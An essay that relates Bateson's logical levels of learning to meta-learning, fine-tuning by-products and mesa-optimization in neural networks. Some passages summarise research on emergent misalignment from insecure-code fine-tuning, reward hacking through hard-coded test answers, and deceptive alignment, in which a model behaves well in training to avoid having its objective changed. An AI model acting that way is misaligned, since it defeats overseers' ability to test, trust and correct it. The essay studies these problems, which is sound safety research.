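Von Goldammer and Paul (2007) gave an early answer in *The Logical Categories of Learning and Communication*, an article named after Bateson's essay. They placed Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, at Learning 0, because the same moves would always lead to the same game. They placed neural networks at Learning I, because training changes their data but not the program's instructions. They reserved Learning II for machines that change their own algorithms on their own, and knew of none.

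| What counts as the learner | Learning 0 | Learning I | Learning II | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | A frozen model answering prompts | Pretraining | Meta-training, which makes later training more effective | Only a change in the weights counts as learning |
| The program that runs the network (von Goldammer and Paul) | Deep Blue | Any neural network in training | No machine so far | Training changes data, not instructions |
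| The running model with its context | An answer that owes nothing to earlier examples | In-context learning | Faster in-context learning after several tasks in one context | The output changes with experience although the weights don't |
| The model together with its training | A single answer | In-context learning | Pretraining | Pretraining changed how the model uses its context |

When someone in the prompt lifts the funnel and finds a raisin, the model's choice of the funnel belongs to two of Bateson's levels, depending on what counts as the learner. If the weights are the learner, the choice is Learning 0, because the same prompt will always produce the same probabilities. If the running model is the learner, the choice is Learning I, because one result has changed it.

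The first row seems too strict about the word "learning". Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare a deployed language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones. Such a patient can still correct a mistake during a conversation, and it would be odd to say he learned nothing from it. The last two rows have a different weakness, because they assume that the examples in a prompt do more than identify a known task. If the examples only identify a task, they are context markers and correct nothing. They may also do something in between, since Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, argue that models handle new tasks by combining known ones.

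Von Goldammer and Paul's row depends on a distinction between data and instructions that is hard to draw in a trained network. The weights are data for the program that multiplies them, but they also determine what the network does with its input, as instructions would. Their proposed test, which is better than their definition, is to train a network on one pattern, then on the reverse, then on the first again, and see whether it adapts faster each time. They wrote that nobody had observed this in a neural network. That may be true of ordinary networks, but Hochreiter's network had learned new functions with fixed weights in 2001, and Wang and colleagues later got fast learning on Harlow's task with the learning rate at zero. Harlow's monkeys didn't arrange their own problems, so the fact that programmers arranged these networks' training doesn't seem a good reason to deny that the networks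 learned by their own effort.

### A series of tasks in one prompt

If pretraining is a language model's Learning II, that learning ends before anyone uses the model. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) tested whether more Learning II can happen afterwards. They gave OpenAI's text-davinci-002 several tasks in a row within one prompt, without changing its weights.

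In the first experiment, the prompt described five machines, each turning an input into an output by its own linear rule plus a little noise. The model predicted five outputs per machine and was given the right answer after each. Preliminary tests had shown a strong bias toward rising functions with positive values, so the researchers drew slopes around −2 and intercepts around −100 to make the model overcome this bias through experience.

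Across 100 runs, the model's errors fell from example to example and from machine to machine. In a regression fitted to the errors, the effect of a later machine was −13.3 and that of a later example −30.6. The model also made predictions before seeing any examples from each new machine. At first it predicted rising functions. After two machines it predicted falling ones, and after three its intercepts had moved to about −100.

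In Harlow's experiment, learning to learn showed only from Trial 2 onward, so a better first guess does not yet qualify. This distinction matters most for another of the experiments, which used tasks from 42 real-world datasets. Most of the improvement there came before the model saw the first example of a new task, apparently because it had picked up the range in which answers fell. This transfer is useful, but it corresponds to a gain on Harlow's Trial 1.

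Better expectations can also make learning faster. A learner needs two points to find a line it knows nothing about, but only one if it already knows that the intercept is about −100, since an output of −210 for an input of 50 then implies a slope of about −2.2. The fitted regression has one effect for examples and one for machines, so it can't separate this kind of gain from a better start.

The prompt in the bandit experiment described a gambler who visits five casinos, each with two slot machines, and makes ten choices in each casino. The machines' average payoffs were unrelated and their labels were random letters, so nothing from earlier casinos could improve the first choice in a new one. Any improvement from casino to casino had to come from better use of the results.

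Over 500 runs, the loss from not choosing the better machine fell significantly from casino to casino, but this effect was only about a seventh as large as that of further choices within a casino. After four casinos, the model did about as well as a simple strategy of always choosing the machine that looks best so far. It had also become more consistent in choosing that machine, a change in how it used its results.

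The model's expectations also improved. When asked how rewarding a machine would be, it gave an average of 545 points before the first casino and 6.5 at the end. Coda-Forno and colleagues say the final expectations closely matched the truth, but the true average was zero. The model may have overestimated because most of the payoffs it saw came from machines it favored, and the better of two machines pays 4.5 on average.

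The bandit result is a modest case of Learning II in a model with frozen weights. The experiment used only five tasks, compared with Harlow's 344 problems, and a model that was old by 2026. In a repeat of the real-world experiment, GPT-4 also improved across tasks but did slightly worse than the older model throughout.

A Harlow series would be a natural next test, but the published ones seem to involve only networks trained for the purpose. The ordinary version would probably be too easy for a current language model, because the model might follow win-stay, lose-shift from the first problem and have no room to improve. McDowell, Brown and Gaylord's win-shift problems would be a better test, because the food moves to the object the learner did not choose. If a model at first repeated its rewarded choice but later switched on Trial 2 of new problems, it would have changed its way of learning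 within the prompt.

Coda-Forno and colleagues' result also shows that pretraining has no fixed level by itself, because Bateson's numbers describe how two processes are related. If pretraining is Learning II in relation to in-context learning because it gave the model that ability, it should be Learning III in relation to the model's faster learning from one casino to the next, which it also made possible.

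A researcher can easily delete the earlier casinos from the prompt and keep the present one, which should remove the speeding-up and leave ordinary in-context learning intact. This separates the records for the two levels, but it doesn't show that the model separately stores what it has learned from them, which is what would make the levels real.

### What fine-tuning teaches besides the task

Bateson thought that character forms as a by-product of learning other things, and fine-tuning can have similar by-products. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a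 misalignment persona* (2026) gives the reported rates as roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code alone therefore can't have caused the misalignment. It depended on the situation in which the model was writing such code, which is close to what Bateson meant by context.

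The examples don't have to be harmful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on eccentric tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and also found some misalignment. Training on popular tastes didn't produce it.

These results fit Bateson's claim about by-products better than his definition of Learning II. A model that gives bad advice on many subjects has changed many responses, and that could just be Learning I spreading widely. To show Learning II, the model would have to learn differently afterwards.

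The change is also easier to undo than Bateson would have expected, since he called Learning II "almost ineradicable". In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) restored alignment by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. Bateson thought Learning II lasts because it confirms itself, but a model can't influence fine-tuning examples that someone else wrote in advance.

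Fine-tuning also probably does not give the model a new character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in a network's activity that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced rates of up to 45.4%. Apparently, the model had learned to portray a misaligned character during pretraining, and fine-tuning made it more likely to do so. This resembles recognising an old task more than learning a new one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) accepts that such a shift occurs but proposes that the model also becomes less able to represent characters.

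"Character" may suggest too much unity. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad material, including risky financial advice. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned. People also misjudge their own characters, so this doesn't rule out the comparison, but a single trait may not explain everything such a model does.

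### Changing the description of the training situation

The security-course result suggests a way to control by-products, which two groups developed in 2025 and called inoculation prompting. Developers put an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior in the training prompts, then leave it out when they use the model. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers in capitalized Spanish. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, from the eccentric tastes and from a third dataset, though the models trained on insecure code still wrote it.

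Tan and colleagues think that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, so training does less to change the model's general behaviour. This is plausible because, with the usual loss, the push toward a response is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives it. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 1% to 95% (invented figures), the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

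In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, applied the method to reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on Python solutions that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for code that would work only on that test, the model later produced more correct solutions and fewer hacks than when it was trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before fine-tuning, although every training example was a hack. Unrelated instructions worked much less well.

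In four comparisons, instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training also tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. This supports the explanation by surprise. But the instructions for the Qwen model worked even though none of them made it hack before training. They may have raised the probability of a hack too little to show in its answers, or something else may be involved. The method is also sensitive to wording. In a test on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made it much less effective.

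Inoculation instructions are context markers in a fairly strict sense, because they classify the situation in which the model is trained on the examples. Tan and colleagues created markers from scratch by training a Qwen model to answer in Spanish after "You are Bob" and in capitals after "You are Alice". They then trained it on capitalized Spanish with one of these sentences in every prompt. "You are Bob" was about as effective as the explicit instruction at keeping the model from picking up Spanish, but "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals.

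The Bob experiment is better evidence of Learning II than emergent misalignment is. The name had nothing to do with Spanish until the first round of training connected them, so that round changed what the model learned from the second. *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* describes a related effect, in which language models more readily absorb the content of text that looks reliable, such as when it comes from an authoritative source. In both cases, earlier training changes how later training affects the weights, as the first row of the table requires for Learning II.

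A marker can also bring the unwanted behavior back. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models still became broadly misaligned under some instructions, including a short one about the kind of code the model writes. Bateson's laboratory animals similarly broke down only when the laboratory's harness and smells were present. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that unwanted behavior can appear under unrelated prompts too. It proposes including a small set of clean examples in different contexts, so that the model can learn to keep the wanted behavior without the unwanted one.

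### Candidates for Learning III

To reach Learning III, a learner would have to get better at forming new ways of learning.

Behrouz and colleagues treat a model and its training as nested learning processes, ordered into levels by how often each one updates. A designer can add any number of levels. In a deployed transformer, attention responds to every new token while the trained weights never change. The researchers propose adding components that update at intermediate rates, and they expect additional levels to produce "higher-order in-context learning". Their model, HOPE, combines a memory built from such components with a part that learns how to update itself.

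Their levels differ from Bateson's, however. Many training programs use momentum, moving the weights by a running total of recent slopes instead of the latest slope alone. Behrouz and colleagues count this total as a separate learning process. Training a layer of linear attention with momentum then involves three nested processes: the attention, the weights and the running total. By this count, ordinary training would have three levels, but nobody would say that a running total has learned to form new ways of learning. Behrouz and colleagues also describe pretraining as in-context learning with all the training data as the context, much as the function *F* turned a monkey's whole life into a single stimulus. They report promising results for HOPE, which may be a better learner than a transformer, but its design alone can't place it at Learning III.

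A system that trains at test time adjusts some of its weights on the material it has just received and then answers. If earlier training set the starting weights so that these adjustments work well, the arrangement is the same as in MAML, with Learning I within a task and Learning II across tasks. The fast learning happens in the network's weights instead of its activity, but this doesn't add a level. If the adjustments were permanent and made later ones more effective, Learning II would continue after deployment, which would be an important change but not Learning III.

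The remaining candidate is a model that helps design the training of its successors. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If pretraining is Learning II, improving how a company does pretraining is formally Learning III. But the learner here is the company, with its staff, computers and successive models. A particular version of Claude doesn't become better at forming ways of learning because its successor does. Bateson allowed for such larger learners when he attributed Learning IV to evolution and individual development together.

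The 26% is weak evidence that this larger learner has reached Learning III. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the figure measures who leads the work rather than what the work achieves. Much of the work could also go into making models cheaper to run or improving abilities they already have. To support the claim, Anthropic would have to show that successive models need less training to become good at learning new classes of task, and that changes to the training process explain the improvement.

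The test imagined earlier for monkeys would cost much less to run on a single model. A long prompt could contain a series of casinos, then linear machines, then win-shift problems and so on. The results would show whether, with each new class, the model needed fewer tasks before it got better at learning them.

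## Whether a learned learning algorithm must have an objective of its own

A learner that gets better at a task does not necessarily have an objective of its own. If all learners did, every language model that learns from its prompt would have an objective that no programmer chose. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of how training could produce such an objective, but it is about systems that search, which may or may not learn.

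### Optimizers that training produces

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights for ones with a low loss. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because the person who designed it did the searching.

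A trained network could itself be an optimizer, for instance if it predicted the outcomes of several plans and chose the best one. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". They call the training process the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses to select networks the base objective. The mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses to select its own outputs.

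The two objectives can differ because they only have to lead to equally good results in training. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, a network is trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. A network whose mesa-objective is to reach red things does just as well in those mazes, but goes to the wrong place when the doors are blue and other objects are red. They call the problem of making the two objectives agree the inner alignment problem.

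"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes a network's mesa-objective from the objective an observer would infer from its behavior. An observer could infer an objective for anything, even a brick, by treating whatever it does as its goal. Whether a network has a mesa-objective depends only on its inner workings. Hubinger told the AI safety podcast AXRP in 2021 that he and his colleagues had defined optimization in "a very mechanistic way".

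*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* gives several reasons why training might produce mesa-optimizers. One is that a network can't store a separate solution for every situation if there are too many of them. A toy model measures optimization in bits, each of which halves the remaining options:

optimization per situation = (*P* − *f*(*x*)) ÷ *N* + *x*

Training supplies *P* bits of optimization in total, and *N* situations each need a different policy. The network itself does *x* bits of optimization in each situation, an ability that takes *f*(*x*) bits of training to build. Suppose that *P* is 1,000 and that each bit of ability takes 50 bits of training (both figures are invented). With ten situations, training that builds no such ability can put 100 bits into each, while training that goes entirely into the ability achieves only 20 in each. With 100 situations,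 the figures are 10 and 20, so building the ability works better.

A preference for short solutions could also lead a network to learn search, even if its training contained only one long maze, because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than the list of turns for that maze. A network that learns to predict people may also need to represent how they choose their actions, and could then use the same process to choose its own.

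Other pressures work against search. Simple rules are enough for tic-tac-toe, and a penalty on running time generally favors ready-made rules over search. Gradient descent also changes a network in small steps, so it may never build a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

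Recent writers differ in how strongly they put the claim. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says only that nothing guarantees that the two objectives coincide. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), pressures of this kind make mesa-optimization likely in capable systems. The toy model doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because variety favors networks that adapt on the spot, and the optimizing they do need not be a search. In Harlow's series, a network can adapt to each new pair of objects by win-stay, lose-shift. This picks one object out of two, which amounts to one bit, without scoring either option.

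Hubinger and colleagues also distinguished mesa-optimization from meta-optimization, in which the task itself is to produce a good optimizer, as with the learned update rules described earlier. A mesa-optimizer can arise in training for any task, if optimizing helps with that task. But they accepted that meta-learning can also work by producing a mesa-optimizer, and they considered research such as Wang and colleagues' 2016 networks and RL² the closest that existing machine learning had come to producing one.

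### A second meaning of the word

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) used "mesa-optimization" in a less demanding sense, for the way a transformer fits a temporary model to its context. Earlier experiments on in-context regression had trained transformers on prompts made up of regression problems, whereas the transformers in the 2023 paper were trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models are.

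In the simplest sequences, each observation depended linearly on the one before. The temporary model, Φ, predicts each observation from the previous one, and the mesa-objective is its squared error on the sequence so far:

*L*(Φ) = ½ Σ (next observation − Φ × observation)²

For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4 gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). These are the same pairs as in the earlier calculation, so each gradient step of size 0.1 again halves the difference between the model's slope and the correct slope of 2.

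A single layer of linear attention learned to take one such step almost exactly. In standard transformers with three and seven layers, errors fell along the sequence almost exactly as they did with three and seven steps of a method the researchers had constructed. The match is more impressive because they had tuned this method for accuracy rather than to imitate the transformers.

Deeper networks were harder to interpret. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a formula with 16 numbers per attention head, instead of 3,200, could reproduce a trained network with six linear layers, but they had difficulty interpreting the formula as mesa-optimization. So they used probes, which recovered the next observation more accurately from later layers, as one would expect if the network were gradually reducing its error.

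*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) shows that this kind of mesa-optimization also depends on the training data. It analyzes a single linear layer and identifies a condition on the data under which training produces a mesa-optimizer. When the data don't meet that condition, the trained layer generally doesn't perform plain gradient descent.

A mesa-objective in this weaker sense can still be wrong for a new task. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their transformers ordinary regression problems, with alternating inputs and outputs. The transformers had learned to pair every item with the next one, so from ten examples they formed ten correct pairs and nine spurious ones, which linked each output to the unrelated input that followed. The transformers' errors rose briefly before falling. As in the case of the red doors, a criterion that worked in training no longer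 fits the task, but here the only consequence is a worse prediction.

### The argument from learning to a goal

The argument that a learned learning algorithm brings a goal with it has four premises:

1. The network runs a learning algorithm that training produced.
2. Every learning algorithm improves by some criterion.
3. The network represents this criterion.
4. A criterion that a network represents steers what the network does in the world.

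If all four are true, the network has a goal that may differ from the base objective. Few people would defend the argument stated this simply, but a similar argument helps explain why Wang and colleagues' networks alarmed some readers in 2020.

That year Adam Scholl published *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI. The post summarized an interview in which Botvinick, one of Wang's co-authors, described how a second learning algorithm had emerged "out of thin air" when his group trained recurrent networks on related tasks. The networks kept learning after their weights were frozen, which one reader took as evidence that mesa-optimization is likely and hard to avoid, though he later became less sure.

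Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result followed from basic theory. If a network's input doesn't show which lever pays best, its choices have to depend on what has happened so far. He compared this to a network playing the video game Pong, whose moves have to depend on where the ball is. Shah was willing to call the result a learning algorithm, but he objected that readers treated something predictable as important news, and that it was practically no evidence of search.

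Nevan Wichers, another commenter, suggested that the network might follow a simple heuristic, such as usually choosing the picture that had recently brought the most reward. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that such networks keep track of the statistics an ideal Bayesian would need. The networks that faced 11 levers support Branwen, because they chose an unrewarding lever for the information it gave about which lever was best. But a network can do even this without searching, by using a fixed rule that converts the size of the first lever's reward into the position of the best lever.

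Scholl's best argument for search came from a two-step task that tests whether a network plans ahead or just repeats choices that were rewarded. Each first choice usually leads to one place and occasionally to another, and either place may hold a reward. If a choice leads to the less usual place and a reward follows, a planner will switch to the other first choice, because that one usually leads to that place. Wang and colleagues' network made choices of this kind.

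However, a table with four entries would produce much the same behavior. The network repeats its first choice if a usual transition led to a reward or an unusual one did not, and otherwise switches. A network could learn this rule over thousands of episodes, so the experiment doesn't establish that the network compares possible futures.

Shah was therefore right that the results were not good evidence of search. But their predictability suggests that learned learning is more common. As Hubinger pointed out in the debate, training can change the weights only after the network has acted, so the network itself has to learn whatever it needs to know before it acts. Any training that succeeds on such tasks must produce some learning of this kind. The premise that networks run learned learning algorithms still holds, at least for small networks and suitable tasks.

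### Whether the network represents a criterion

The claim that every learning algorithm improves by some criterion is trivially true if an observer may supply the criterion. The network that predicted coin tosses only has to count heads and tails, without comparing predictions or calculating the loss. *Meta-learned models of cognition* describes such learning algorithms as Bayes-optimal, but they are optimal for the tasks and loss that researchers chose, which doesn't imply that the algorithms contain the loss.

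In-context regression is a harder case because the network's calculation matches a gradient step, and a gradient is the slope of some loss. But the match doesn't determine which loss. In the earlier derivation, one step that reduced the squared error moved *w* from zero to η Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. A step that raises the agreement between outputs and predictions, defined as Σ *y*ᵢ(*w*·*x*ᵢ), moves *w* to the same place. The two objectives are different because a learner can raise the agreement without limit by making *w* larger.

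More layers can reveal the difference. With the earlier examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.1 and the new input 3, the two objectives lead to these predictions:

| Layers | Reducing squared error | Raising agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 9.0 |

The correct answer is 6, and only the first method settles on it. So the deeper networks give von Oswald and colleagues better grounds for naming the squared error as the criterion than the simple case does.

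Even then, the loss may exist only implicitly, in the form the update takes, since no part of the network has to calculate how large the squared error is. The lack of this calculation may not disqualify the network as an optimizer. Gradient descent in ordinary training doesn't need the size of the loss either, only its slope, and Hubinger and colleagues still count it as one. But in a training program, a programmer can swap in a different loss and the rest of the program will reduce that one. In the transformer, the squared error is built into how the attention layers combine the examples, so there may be no separate part to replace.

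This suggests a test similar to the one for Bateson's levels. A network represents its criterion separately if an experimenter can change the criterion and the rest of the procedure then works toward the new one. A network could fail this test and still have a goal. People clearly pursue goals, although presumably an experimenter could not exchange them by altering one place in the brain. A criterion spread through a network could likewise guide its behavior, but it would be harder to find, and researchers would have less reason to expect it to stay the same in new situations.

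Abram Demski had questioned the emphasis on search before the 2020 debate. His essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection, which looks through many options and picks one, from control, which acts step by step without trying out alternatives. A thermostat is a controller. Demski notes that a controller need not explicitly represent its target, so an observer may have to infer it, and there may be no single correct answer. A system can still have an adjustable target without searching. A thermostat with a dial, for example, would pass the replacement test because turning the dial gives it a new target.

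Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives, though they assumed that it was reason enough to expect them. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik later recommended another account of his as a complement to the paper he had co-written with them, partly because it "deemphasises the mechanism of optimisation". Putting less emphasis on the mechanism extends the worry to more systems, but also makes it harder to tell from a network's inner workings whether the worry applies to that network.

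### A false reward signal

A network trained on Harlow's task seems more likely to have a goal than one that does regression, because it receives a reward and makes choices. Suppose an experimenter freezes its weights and reverses the reward signal in its input, so that a wrong choice looks rewarded and a correct one looks punished. If the network follows win-stay, lose-shift, it will choose the wrong photograph from Trial 2 onward. Over six trials, it will average 0.5 correct choices and 5.5 choices that look rewarded.

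This is only a thought experiment, but the predicted behavior is plausible, since Wang and colleagues changed the preferences of a frozen network by altering the prediction error in its input. Although training rewarded correct choices, the network appears to have acquired a different objective, which is to increase the signal in its input regardless of the real reward.

But an ideal learner that cared only about the real reward would make the same choices, because the signal had always been accurate in training. It would treat the number as evidence about which photograph is correct, and the experimenter has falsified that evidence. Wichers argued similarly in the 2020 debate that, for the network, the reward input is "just another component of the state". A bare win-stay, lose-shift rule would also produce these choices, without any objective. So the experiment can't show what the network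 pursues, or whether it pursues anything.

A better experiment would include false signals in training and mark them, perhaps with a red light that the network can see. If the network learned to do the opposite of what the signal indicated whenever the light was on, a high number by itself could not be its objective. But this result would apply only to the newly trained network, and the original might still have been different.

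### From a criterion to action

The premise that a represented criterion steers action in the world doesn't hold for the transformer in the regression case, even if that network represents the squared error. The error is measured on examples already in the context, which no output can change, so the network can reduce it only by adjusting its temporary model. Someone may act on the resulting prediction, but the prediction's effects played no part in how the network computed it.

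A language model's outputs become part of its context, so the model might in principle write text that makes its later predictions easier. But to choose text for that reason, it would have to predict and compare the effects of different texts, which fitting past examples doesn't involve.

A planner does have an objective of its own. It predicts where several courses of action would lead, scores each predicted future and does whatever leads to the best one. The scoring determines what the planner aims for, so if an experimenter replaced that part, the network would plan just as competently for something else. If it learned in mazes with red doors, it might give high scores to red things in general. In a maze where something else was red, better planning would then only make it more reliable at reaching the wrong object.

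But a planner doesn't have to learn from experience. Deep Blue scored the positions its possible moves led to, but von Goldammer and Paul placed it at Learning 0. Conversely, the coin-counting network learns without scoring anything. Having an objective and running a learning algorithm are separate properties, so finding one in a network is weak evidence of the other.

Learning and search can still occur together. A network might learn from its context how an unfamiliar environment works and then use what it has learned to plan. Current language models can also write out several options and compare them, which makes the search partly visible in the text. The criterion for comparing them often comes from the user's request, so it need not be an objective that training stored in the weights, though such an objective could also influence the comparison.

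Demski offered a better reason for concern, which doesn't require the network to represent an objective. In his view, systems range from those that only identify a task they already know to those that learn freely from what they encounter. Training tightly constrains what the first kind will do but leaves the second more room to become competent at something nobody intended. He regarded the bandit results as only slight evidence about this, but thinking the question through made him expect inner alignment problems more strongly.

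This argument assumes little more than that the network runs a learning algorithm, so it avoids most of the objections above. Its conclusion is also weaker, because a network can be hard to predict without pursuing anything. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski described the heart of the problem as "the conspicuous absence of a formal connection" between the outer objective and the mesa-objective. Without such a connection, researchers can neither guarantee that the two objectives will match nor infer a particular mismatch.

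The most serious form of the worry is what Hubinger and colleagues call "deceptive alignment", in which a mesa-optimizer behaves well in training so that training will not change its objective. They set three further conditions for this: its objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights, it must know that training is selecting it by a different objective, and it must expect this pressure to end. Such a strategy would not help the regression learner, because its temporary model disappears with the prompt. A planner would meet the conditions only if its scores covered events after the present episode and it knew a good deal about its own training.

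## Evidence about the objectives of trained networks

Hubinger and colleagues imagined a network that heads for red things when it should head for doors. Two years later, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained real networks that failed in much the same way (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

### Agents that go to the wrong place

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin earns 10 points and is the only reward. During training, it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to use them for something other than the reward it trained on. An agent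 that got stuck would instead have lost the skill itself, which is usually less worrying.

Running to the right had always earned the same 10 points as going for the coin, so the reward did not favor either behavior. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze experiment that closely resembles the red doors, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases.

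It is less clear that the CoinRun agent had an internal objective. Its network has an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which predicts how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's training. The critic's predictions were highest at the end wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it and kept going in all 114 cases in which it got that far. The critic is the part of the network that most resembles a record of what is valuable, yet it did not determine where the agent went. A habit of moving right would explain the behavior even if the network represented no target, and Langosco and colleagues say that they have not demonstrated mesa-optimization.

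Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define a goal by behavior alone, so their cases don't establish what is inside a network either. One case is relevant here because the agent learns within each episode. It has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present for part of the episode, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the order after it left. When the researchers supplied a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed it, repeatedly lost points, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Training had apparently taught it to learn from a partner but not from its own losses, even though its score was always among its inputs and a rule as simple as win-stay, lose-shift could have corrected its behavior.

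Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples show that it happens but not how often. Later work has concentrated on preventing it. Suppose the coin is in an unusual place in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so training to maximize that average does little to correct it. The agent's regret in a level is the best possible reward minus the reward it gets, and in the rare level it may miss the whole reward. That level therefore matters much more when training minimizes the largest expected regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can persist when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In the paper's grid-world tests, regret-based methods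 were more robust than ordinary training on randomized levels, though they did not always find the ideal policy. The method presumably works only if training can generate the levels that expose the wrong goal.

A second remedy is to let the agent keep learning. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent designed to do this learned to go for the coin by training further in the new levels, even though it received no reward information there. So learning after the original training can correct a wrong goal as well as create one.

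### Networks that plan

Some networks trained on games search internally. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that had learned the game from reward. They found internal activity that predicts the network's moves about 50 steps ahead and influences them. This plan gets longer and better over the first few steps. Training encourages the network to sometimes walk in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it touches a box.

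Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out part of the method in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that the network keeps several maps of the board, one or more for each direction. High activity at a square means that the network will push a box from there in that map's direction. The network's connections extend these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares, and put negative values at obstacles. The programmers had not supplied a model of how a push changes the board, so the network had learned part of one. Bush and colleagues (2025) could make such a network follow a different plan by altering the activity that represents the plan, which is the most direct evidence that the plan affects the network's moves.

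Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found something similar in the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that treats each square of the board as a language model treats a token. They used activation patching, which replaces the activity at one point in a network with activity from a different input and measures how much the output changes. In tactical puzzles, the destination squares of later moves were unusually important for the network's choice of its next move. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network finds a single best line, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

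*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to as many as seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that the network considers several lines of play, which brings it closer to search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. But the look-ahead varies greatly from position to position, and it doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes puzzles in which the look-ahead works normally but the network's learned preferences for certain moves override it.

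The replacement test from the previous section helps identify what these planners aim for. The Sokoban network plans backward from the marked squares in the picture, so moving the marks should change its plans. That part of the target comes from the input. The network learned how to connect boxes to marks in training, and the studies don't identify a separate score for finished plans that an experimenter could replace. As far as anyone has shown, the networks plan for what training rewarded. The CoinRun agent had the wrong target but no known search, and none of these experiments found a learned search that served a wrong objective.

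### Whose criterion an in-context learner follows

A network that learns during use might get its criterion for success from the rewards it receives or from its earlier training. In 2022 Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on the histories of reinforcement-learning programs, from their first clumsy attempts to skilled play, a method they called algorithm distillation. The transformer then got better at new tasks from one attempt to the next, even though its weights were frozen. They had trained it only to predict the next action in the histories, not to earn reward. It improves because the programs it imitates improved. If those programs had steadily got worse, the same training would presumably have produced a transformer that gets worse with practice.

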